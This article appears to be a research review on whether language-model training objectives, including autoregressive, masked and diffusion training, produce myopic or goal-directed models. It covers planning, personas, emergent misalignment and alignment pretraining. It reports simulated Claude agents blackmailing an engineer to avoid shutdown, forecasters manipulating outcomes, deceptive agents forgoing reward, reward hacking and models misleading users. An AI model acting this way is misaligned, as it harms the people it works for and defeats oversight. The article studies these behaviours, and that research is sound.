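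Ordinary text requires much less of this preparation. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 per token with normal training and 3.40 with stop-gradients. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier activations therefore came from features that were already useful for the present prediction and happened to help later. In another test, a model read the ordinary model's stored activations, so it didn't have to prepare any of its own. Its loss was 3.26, which means that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss on the present token by only about 0.02.

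Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found, as in the Conjecture experiments, that stop-gradients hurt performance more in larger models. But the Pythia models started with weights from normal training, so some of the drop in performance may come from having to unlearn what they had learned.

Blocking gradients between layers has a similar effect. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divides a model's layers into blocks and gives each block its own next-token loss. With four blocks, the first block predicted almost as well as the whole stack and did little to prepare features for the blocks above. So one part of a network learns to prepare features for another mainly when gradients connect them. Here, though, the harm from blocking gradients fell slightly as models grew, from 0.132 at 125 million parameters to 0.112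 at 400 million in one design.

### Why preparation is different from influence

All this preparation happens inside the model. It could make later words easier to predict by having useful information ready, but could training also push it to choose an earlier word that makes the later ones easier? Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, answered this with a small model in a comment on the 2023 post. An input x comes with two things to predict, first z₁ and then z₂. The model has three parts:

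- f turns the input into an internal representation, y = f(x).
- g₁ predicts z₁ from y.
- g₂ predicts z₂ from y and the true z₁.

The loss on z₁ trains f and g₁, and the loss on z₂ trains f and g₂. Because both losses train f, it may give up some accuracy on z₁ to gain more on z₂. But g₁, which predicts z₁, receives no gradient from the loss on z₂. Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but is complicated when z₁ is 1. Predicting z₁ = 0 more often would not make z₂ easier to predict, because g₂ receives the true z₁ whatever g₁ predicted.

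For the same reason, training doesn't teach the model to hide information in its output for use in later predictions. Let z₁ be the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ the eleventh, 89. If g₂ were too small to calculate Fibonacci numbers, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. Then g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34. But g₂ never receives those decimals during training, and they make the prediction of z₁ worse, so training removes them.

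Part of this argument depends on teacher forcing. If g₂ received the model's own prediction of z₁ and gradients could flow through that prediction, the loss would reward f for making g₁ output something useful for predicting z₂.

The same point can be put in numbers. Suppose the first token of a text is A or B, each half of the time. After A the rest is certain, and after B even a perfect model needs 3 bits to predict it. (A bit is the loss from giving the correct token a probability of one half.) Let q be the probability that the model gives to A. Under teacher forcing, the expected loss is:

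Loss on fixed data = −½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q) + ½ × 0 + ½ × 3

The last two terms always add up to 1.5 bits, because the data determine how often B occurs. Suppose training instead scored the model on how predictable its own continuations are. The model would write B with probability 1 − q, so its expected later loss would be 3 × (1 − q).

| Probability of A | Loss on fixed data (first token + rest) | Loss on the model's own text (first token + rest) |
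|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 + 1.50 = 2.50 bits | 1.00 + 1.50 = 2.50 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.74 + 1.50 = 3.24 bits | 0.47 + 0.30 = 0.77 bits |
| 1 | Infinite | 0 |

When the model trains on fixed data, it does best by predicting the true probability, 0.5, and this would hold even if B added 300 bits to the loss. When it trains on its own text and is scored the same way, it does best by always writing A.

### The same result for the other objectives

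Masked, denoising and diffusion objectives also use fixed data, so they don't reward influence either. To see this in the same example, suppose the rest of the text is a single word. After A, that word is always "end", and after B, it is one of eight other words, all equally likely.

If only the first word is missing, the second reveals it, and a perfect model has no loss. If only the second is missing, the expected loss is 1.5 bits, as before. If both are missing, the model should give "end" a probability of one half and each of the other words one sixteenth, for an expected loss of 2.5 bits on the second word. Raising the probability of A to 0.9 increases the expected loss on the first word from 1 bit to 1.74 bits and leaves the loss on the second at 2.5 bits. The training program chose the gaps and the text already existed, so a prediction in one gap can't change the correct answer in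 another.

*Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) shows that, in the general case, the reducible part of the masked diffusion loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the true probabilities given the visible words. This divergence is the expected extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. T5 and block diffusion also learn from the true earlier text, and the wrong words in uniform diffusion don't depend on the model.

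The objectives differ more on the other two kinds of myopia. A masked model's input includes most of the later text, so the model has less need to predict that text. In BERT and LLaDA, each position can use the activations from every other position, so gradients from the loss at one position can reach both earlier and later ones. The loss also skips most visible positions in BERT and all of them in LLaDA, so the computation at those positions is trained only to help predictions elsewhere.

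| Objective | Does it reward thinking about later text? | Does it reward computation that helps other predictions? | Does it reward influencing the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes, because later text helps to explain the next token | Yes, at later positions | No |
| Masked | Yes, but the model can read most of it | Yes, in both directions | No |
| Denoising | Yes, especially within a gap | Yes, from the damaged text to the gaps and from earlier to later output | No |
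| Diffusion | Yes, especially when most tokens are missing | Yes, in both directions, but usually only within one step | No |
| Block diffusion | Yes, within the block and beyond it | Yes, in both directions within a block and from earlier blocks to later ones | No |

In one respect, standard masked diffusion does less than autoregressive training to make a model's computation useful for later steps. Training applies the loss to one masked copy of a text at a time, so no gradient connects one step of generation to the next. The model also recomputes its activations at each step and carries over only the words it has filled in. An autoregressive model reuses its earlier activations, which training has shaped to help predict later words.

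Some diffusion models pass vectors as well as words from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind's model calculates a vector for each position from its latest predictions. Training could teach early steps to prepare for later ones through these vectors, but only if gradients flow through them.

A sampler can favour predictable text even though training doesn't. *DUEL* (2026) points out that a masked diffusion model defines a different distribution of texts for each rule about which gap to fill next. Suppose a model's probabilities are all correct and both words are missing. The sampler draws a word for each gap, keeps the one with the higher probability (choosing at random if they tie), and then fills the other gap again. It will write A 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, because "end" is more probable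 than any of its eight rivals and so is more likely to be kept, and keeping "end" forces the first word to be A.

### Does settling many positions together favour distant outcomes?

Some people argue that diffusion could still make a model more goal-directed, because the model generates many positions together and can reason backwards from an outcome. A commenter on *Generative episodic objectives for safe AI*, a forum post about the safety of text predictors, argues this using robot planners as an example. An autoregressive model only needs internal representations that predict the next element, whereas a diffusion model has to recover a whole sequence from every kind of corruption. According to the commenter, a strong diffusion planner may therefore learn to trace consequences from much further in the future, even in situations unlike its training data, and could then apply this skill to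 the wrong goal. The commenter accepts that the loss does not specifically reward this.

Diffusion models use later text to decide earlier text. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which the final answer comes before the working. The autoregressive Gemma model had to write the answer first, so it wrote −1 and corrected itself later. DiffusionGemma revised the answer and the working together and reached the correct answer, −25. The answer-first format favoured diffusion, though, and an autoregressive model can avoid the difficulty by writing the working first.

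*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* gives stronger evidence that joint prediction matters. When a normal masked diffusion model predicts the token for one gap, it can use the activations at the other gaps, including those that the sampler won't fill until later. He, Welleck and Fried trained a second version that could use only the visible tokens and the gap being predicted. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra logic puzzles. The normal model had evidently been using the activations at unfilled gaps to help predict the gap being filled.

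But the same work shows that this advantage doesn't depend on diffusion. Autoregressive models trained with an additional loss for predicting several tokens ahead largely caught up on these puzzles, and often overtook diffusion models that filled gaps in random order. Whether a model is trained to predict one token or several seems to matter more than whether it uses autoregression or diffusion.

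This kind of lookahead is also short in current models. DiffusionGemma writes in sections of 256 tokens, and later tokens can affect earlier ones only within the same section. Engels and colleagues found signs of reasoning out of order, but the most likely tokens at intermediate steps were mostly guesses about the final text, and they found little sign of separate reasoning between steps. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that tokens far from the known context can fit it poorly, and adds a stage of fine-tuning to correct this.

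A more basic objection, made in a reply to the original comment, is that a diffusion model for text still learns to produce texts like those in its training data, and its loss covers only the current text. The model can use the last page of a detective story to infer which clues the first page probably contains without wanting the story to end that way.

This answers the claim that diffusion rewards influence, but not the claim about unfamiliar situations, where the loss doesn't determine what a model will do. The comment includes no experiment to support the second claim. The existing evidence suggests that joint prediction makes models better at meeting distant constraints, which would help a user steer a model and also help a model pursue a goal it had acquired in some other way.

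### What ends consequence-blindness

The argument from fixed data fails when the model's outputs affect the data or the score. This can happen in at least three ways, not all of which reward influencing the future.

**Text written by models.** Much new training text comes from earlier language models. If an earlier model began texts with A 60% of the time, a successor trained on those texts learns to predict A with probability 0.6. The first model's error persists, but each training step treats the text as given, so nothing rewards the successor for raising that share. Selecting which texts to keep can raise it. If a quality filter removed half of the texts beginning with B from a collection split evenly between A and B, the share beginning with A would rise to two thirds.

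If a model concludes that it is predicting its own output, any value of q is accurate, because the text will follow whatever the model predicts. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says that it isn't clear what a model should output in this case, and adds that larger models often seem to realise they are generating text because their output drifts away from human writing. One commenter doubted that base models say they are language models without prompting and asked for a reproducible demonstration. Others said they had seen it, but one of them could not share the outputs.

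**Predictions that affect what they predict.** The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. This guarantee normally assumes that the forecast can't change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds the assumption stated explicitly in work from 1956.

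Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes:

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for the bank run would each make themselves true. All three are equally honest, but under the logarithmic loss the 60% forecast has an average loss of 0.97 bits, compared with 0.47 for the other two. An AI that chose its forecast to minimise this loss would therefore avoid 60%, because an uncertain outcome is harder to predict. It would do better still by being slightly dishonest and publishing 97%, which raises the true probability to about 94% and reduces the average loss to 0.36 bits.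 The AI with the best score would make the bank run almost certain and also exaggerate its probability.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. For questions with two possible outcomes, scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but only with enormous differences in reward between similar forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and describes a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model.

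These results assume a forecaster that takes its own influence into account, which standard training doesn't necessarily produce. Suppose developers publish a forecast, observe how often bank runs follow, train the model to match that frequency, and repeat. If the first forecast is 50%, the true probability of a run is 47.6%, so the next forecast is lower, and the process continues down to 10%. A first forecast of 70% rises to 90%. Both final forecasts are self-fulfilling. The starting point determines which one the model reaches, and the training doesn't compare how predictable the two outcomes are.

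So it matters whether training holds the outcome fixed during each update. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods that hold it fixed lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. Retraining a language model on text that earlier models influenced is similar, whether the loss is autoregressive or diffusion. Such retraining can produce self-fulfilling predictions without rewarding the model for choosing among them.

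**On-policy training.** In on-policy training, a model learns from its own outputs, usually with a reward for good ones. Each token it writes affects its score through the text that follows, so training can reward the model for choosing a token that improves its later output. A later comment on the 2023 post makes this point about OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason in text before answering. Each token of o1's reasoning becomes an input to later computation, so its choice of tokens is no longer consequence-blind. Developers can train both autoregressive and diffusion models this way, and doing so may well affect goal-directedness more than the original training objective.

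### Why a myopic loss does not guarantee a myopic model

A loss determines what training rewards, but not how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), which Evan Hubinger co-wrote, therefore argues that myopic training doesn't ensure myopic cognition.

The post illustrates the problem with a button. Pressing it gives an agent 1 point now and costs its successor in the next round 10 points. An agent that cares only about the present round should always press, but the post describes ways in which such an agent might still refrain:

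- The agent may reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If both press, the agent gains 1 point and loses 10. If neither presses, it loses nothing, so refraining looks 9 points better.
- The agent may not know which round it is in. Suppose pressing costs 10 points to every agent after round 1,000. An agent that gives itself more than a 10% chance of being one of them expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains.
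- The agent may simply have a different short-term goal, such as not pressing the button, so knowing that it is myopic isn't enough to predict what it will do.

Refraining from pressing the button stands for deception, in which a model gives up some reward now to gain more later. Limiting how far ahead an agent plans doesn't fully solve the problem. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* observes that nobody knows how to choose the limit, since a short one may make the agent useless and a long one may leave room for deception. It proposes instead that an agent treat other agents' decisions, and its own later decisions, as things its present action can't affect.

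*Generative episodic objectives for safe AI* replies that the reasoning in the button examples would not lower a text predictor's loss, so gradient descent would remove any complicated machinery that performs it. In the post's example, a model with human-level understanding knows that malicious code it writes could spread copies of the model, which would improve its future predictions, or disable pesticide equipment, which would increase the number of insects. Training gives the model no more reason to care about its future predictions than about the insects.

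This is a good reason to doubt that prediction alone would create elaborate schemes, particularly if they used capacity the model needed for other things. It is a weaker reason to doubt that prediction would create tendencies that don't hurt performance during training, or that come from abilities the model needs anyway. Predicting the moves of a skilled strategist requires some grasp of strategy, and a model that has it might apply it in new situations. The same is true of autoregressive, masked, denoising and diffusion models. Even a fully consequence-blind model will write the plans of a power-seeking character if that is how the text would probably continue.

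## Goals learned from the data and the characters a model imitates

A model can learn a great deal about people who try to influence the future even if its training loss doesn't reward the model for doing so. Most writing serves some purpose, and much of it describes people pursuing goals, so to predict text well, a model must predict what those people will do.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story the model completed, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, the model needs some representation of what David wants and how a lukewarm reference would help him, but it doesn't need goals of its own.

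### How a predictor learns about goals

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave an early and precise version of this argument. People have beliefs and desires, which lead them to form intentions, which lead them to write particular words. The training data contain only the words, but the earlier stages determine which words are likely. If a stands for a possible type of author, then:

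p(next token | context) = Σₐ p(a | context) × p(next token | a, context)

The first factor is the probability that an author of type a wrote the context, and the second is the probability that such an author would write this token next. A network doesn't have to calculate the sum this way, but its predictions will match the result if they are accurate.

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A authors believe the statements in set A, B authors believe those in set B, and O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author. Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and authors pick at random from the statements they believe. After one statement from set A, the probability that an A author is writing rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and the next statement has a 5/6 chance of also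 coming from set A.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling their authors. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an O author. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to their average for A articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned to represent the author and used this representation to generate text. But the network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, because one article it generated could contradict the next.

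Real text gives similar results. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One neuron still learned to track whether a review was positive, and it predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

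None of this depends on predicting from left to right. Andreas cites a study of T5 and BART, which were both trained by denoising, as evidence that models represent beliefs. The formula also holds for masked and diffusion models if "next token" is replaced with "hidden token" and the context includes the visible words on both sides.

Marks and colleagues credit several earlier writers with the same general idea, including the pseudonymous author janus, who wrote about it in 2022. People who take this view often call the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. They compare the model to the laws of physics, which have no goals themselves but govern people who do. On this view, a model can produce highly goal-directed text for one prompt and aimless text for another without any change in its weights.

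### From many characters to one assistant

A base model can imitate many different people. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that base models simulate people better than chat assistants do, because assistants tend to produce stereotypes when they play a role. A short sample of someone's dialogue is enough for a base model to continue as that person.

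According to Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning mostly selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. If so, some of an assistant's apparent goals should come from the training documents rather than from anything developers rewarded. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and started its private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that any part of Claude's fine-tuning encouraged this goal. The example suggests that the model drew a plausible answer from its training documents. It doesn't show that Claude was hiding a goal, because the words the researchers supplied already implied that it had one.

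Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's character broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues suggest that this happens because someone who secretly puts security flaws in code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. If the user in the training prompts asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of malice, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

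Several findings suggest that the characters involved in emergent misalignment come from pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect even in models without safety training. Marks and colleagues note that one pattern of activations that strongly controls the effect in GPT-4o also appears when the model reads quotes from morally questionable characters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a pretrained model's activations on test questions could predict how well aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning.

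In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested cause and effect more directly. They found a direction in the activations of a misaligned Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers to a broad range of questions, though only 2.83% of the time.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose instead that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent characters and tell them apart, rather than simply selecting a bad one. Under either explanation, what the model learned about people during pretraining affects how it behaves after later training.

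### Could the predictor have a goal of its own?

The opposing view is that a good enough predictor of goal-seekers may come to contain a goal-seeker itself. A separate planning mechanism for every character would waste capacity, so the network might instead learn one general planner that works towards whatever goal the current character has. Marks and colleagues similarly describe the simulation of characters as a flexible ability that training can reuse for many goals. The worry is that such a planner could come to pursue a goal that none of the characters has.

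People disagree about whether the network has goals of its own, apart from those of the characters it imitates. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. On the "operating system" view, the network has no goals and only runs the characters. A third possibility is a simple routing mechanism that pursues an aim by switching between characters. Suppose a network can imitate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then mislead users even though neither character lies.

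Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect an assistant's goals to come mainly from the characters it imitates. Fine-tuning may teach a model little that is new, and adapting an existing character is an easy way to produce the behaviour that developers want. But networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, without human examples, can play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require human characters. Both reasons may therefore weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning.

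Most of this debate concerns fine-tuned models. The usual view is that base models only predict, although some people suspect that even a base model could be an agent that uses its predictions for its own ends.

Marks and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, using prompts in which a coin toss decides which of two tasks a user gives an AI. Each prompt ended just before the result. In one, heads meant calculating the odds of a dice roll and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was completing the user's message rather than its own. Across 50 prompts with different tasks, it gave the outcome it preferred a much higher probability, while the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

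The base model's 50% result supports the view that it was only predicting, since a fair coin lands on each side half the time. This evidence is limited because the test covered only a few preferences, and a hidden agent that chose to predict accurately would also give 50%. The fine-tuned model's result is harder to reconcile with the strict view that the model is still a pure predictor. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may have affected text that it isn't supposed to be writing.

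Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, leans towards the character-based view. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast episode with him, he guesses that most sophisticated agency in models works through characters rather than a hidden alien agent. He sees reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how training scores it, as a possible exception because it may reflect a drive for reward that isn't fully part of the Assistant character.

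### Changing only the documents

In early tests, Perez and colleagues asked models questions about their goals (*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, 2022). Larger models expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Training on human feedback also made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. These comparisons varied model size and training after pretraining, so they don't show how much the pretraining documents matter.

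In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the training documents while keeping the next-token objective. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first version learned from ordinary text. For the second, they replaced most discussion of AI with other text. For the third, they added invented papers, news articles and stories about AIs that behaved badly, and for the fourth, they added similar documents about AIs that behaved well. The added documents made up about 1% of the training data.

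They then gave each base model 4,174 scenarios. In each, the model chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intended. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios, and the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

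| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that it leaned towards either kind of action. The increase to 51% is also small, and it didn't carry over to the other scenarios. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect. Some of the drop to 9% may come from memorizing very similar situations, but the drop from 40% to 6% on the other scenarios suggests that the model had learned something more general about how AIs behave.

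The timing of these documents mattered as well as their quantity. Adding about half a billion tokens of them at the end of training changed the base model more than spreading about ten times as many tokens throughout training.

The effect also lasted through fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs was now less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove later. The documents about good behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment.

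The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences in these results could be due to chance. A choice between two written options shows what the model predicts an AI character would do, but not whether the model would carry out a long plan.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how models act. The researchers used simulated situations in which an AI agent can do something unethical to achieve its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did. They concluded that the models' safety training had covered too few such situations, so the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

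To change these expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large, carefully built set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, 14 million tokens of stories alone significantly reduced misbehaviour compared with a model that had the same chat training but no stories. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

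The models did not fully adopt the character in the documents, though. They answered "what do you think" differently from questions about what Claude thinks. This suggests that a model can learn how a character behaves without always behaving that way itself.

In both experiments, a modest change in the documents greatly changed how often a model chose power or survival over its developers' wishes, even though the training objective stayed the same. If a diffusion model and an autoregressive model learned from different texts, a similar gap between them would therefore reveal little about diffusion.

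### Characters in diffusion models

Nobody appears to have published a test of LLaDA, Dream or DiffusionGemma for stable characters, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or emergent misalignment. Nobody appears to have compared these behaviours across training objectives on equal data either.

Safety research on diffusion models has studied other behaviour, such as how often LLaDA complies with harmful requests (*Beyond Token Positions*, 2026). In one of that paper's sample responses, the researchers inserted the start of a refusal into a base model's answer to a question about starting a cult, and the model presented the refusal as something a chatbot might say. In another, they inserted a phrase of agreement into a safety-trained model's answer, and the result contained both a refusal and a list of instructions. The first response looks like a model imitating a character, and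 the second looks like two characters in one answer, but these are single examples that the researchers' insertions helped to create.

Generating several words at once could make a diffusion model's characters less consistent. For example, suppose each statement in Andreas's encyclopedia is one token, and a diffusion model with perfect predictions starts an article by filling in two statements in the same step. It chooses each statement separately, so the two come from different sets half the time. In the real encyclopedia, two statements from the same article come from different sets only one sixth of the time, because only O authors mix the sets.

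A prompt that makes it clear who the author is removes most of this problem. If the article already contains five statements from set A, a model that fills in the next two together takes them from different sets 3.0% of the time, compared with the correct rate of 1.5%. Diffusion models might therefore have more trouble keeping to one character in open-ended writing than in a conversation with detailed instructions.

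Researchers already have most of what they need to test this. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* provide matched pairs of models, though neither examines goals or characters. Tice and colleagues have released their documents and scenarios, so someone could add those documents to the training data of both kinds of model and compare how much each model's choices in the scenarios change.

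*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil, and then adds that direction back to see how strongly the trait appears in the model's responses. The researchers applied this method to saved versions of one autoregressive model from different stages of pretraining. Applying it to a matched pair, with a native diffusion model rather than a converted one such as Dream, could show whether diffusion models form such characters earlier or later than autoregressive models do, or represent them less clearly.

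## Plans found inside trained models

The text "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an" if the noun that follows is "accountant" and with "a" if it is "bookkeeper". To predict the article well, a model needs some information about the noun after it.

In 2022, people debating whether GPT-3 was myopic used its choice between "a" and "an" as a simple test. When one of them described a fierce orange animal from India, GPT-3 gave "a" the higher probability, as in "a tiger". For a clever great ape from Indonesia, as in "an orangutan", it gave "a" and "an" nearly equal probabilities, even though "a" is much more common in English. The trial was informal, and the two descriptions differed in ways that could have favoured one article even if GPT-3 wasn't looking ahead to the noun.

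The participants also disagreed about what success would show. A model that works out "orangutan" in order to choose "an" doesn't have cognitive myopia, because it is predicting a later word, but it could still have value myopia, because doing so improves its present prediction. Wu and colleagues' experiments on value myopia measured how much preparing for later tokens helps. In GPT-2, most of the benefit was a by-product of predicting the present token. Other researchers have since looked for plans inside models.

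### Reading a plan and changing it

There are two standards of evidence for a plan inside a model. The weaker standard requires only that a probe can predict a later word from the activations at an earlier position. The stronger one requires that changing those activations also changes the text.

A successful probe is weak evidence of planning because the activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model has no need to plan.

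They also found this problem in real models. They asked several models to continue a short story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained probes to predict which of four animals the model would choose. The probes read only the activations at the end of the prompt, but for Llama-3 8B they scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of a perfect 1 at most layers. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change.

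Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. An internal representation of a later word or idea must cause the model to write that word or idea, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to it, which they call backward planning. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would still write "is" first, so this is only forward planning.

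### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen ran the article test more systematically, using 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". They tested autoregressive Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Every model chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models never chose "an", but accuracy on "an" rose with size after that and passed 80% in the largest model.

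The researchers used transcoders to see how the largest model did this. Transcoders are extra networks that reproduce the output of part of a model using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. In the accountant example, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they activated other features that make the model more likely to output "an".

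Setting such features to zero made models less likely to choose "an" where they had correctly chosen it before. Multiplying them by five made models much more likely to choose "an" where they had wrongly failed to, while boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because models choose "a" by default.

When the researchers changed the "accountant" features but froze all the others, the effect on "an" became much weaker. Much of the effect therefore passed through intermediate features, as we would expect if the model works out the article from the noun. If the "accountant" features only promoted "an" directly, because the two words often occur together, freezing the other features would have made little difference.

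The smaller models failed even though they had the necessary information. In a related test, models had to continue "Now there" after a passage in which there were five dogs and four left. Small models got the number right but did not use it early enough to choose the correct verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

Even the larger models had learned this skill only for some tasks. When they had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", none got more than about 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, depending on how much planning lowers the loss.

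Most of these experiments used models that were fine-tuned after pretraining. The Qwen-3 base models were slightly better than the fine-tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", but much worse at choosing "is" over "are". Self-supervised training alone can therefore produce this kind of look-ahead.

### Planning a rhyme

Writing a rhyme requires a model to look further ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. This is evidence of both forward and backward planning, because the words before the rhyme changed to fit the rhyme.

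Other models can write a rhyme without such a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model on 985 opening lines, and it wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound, the second line ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning.

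Researchers tested for backward planning by removing the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then steering the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each line. It produced that rhyme about equally often from both lines, so the altered words did not make the rhyme any more likely than the original ones did. The model seems to write most of the line without much planning for the rhyme, and then to refer back to the first line as it nears the end.

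Larger models showed some signs of planning short phrases. Boosting a feature for "night" could lead a model to write "in the night". But when the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs were coherent, contained the word and led up to it properly.

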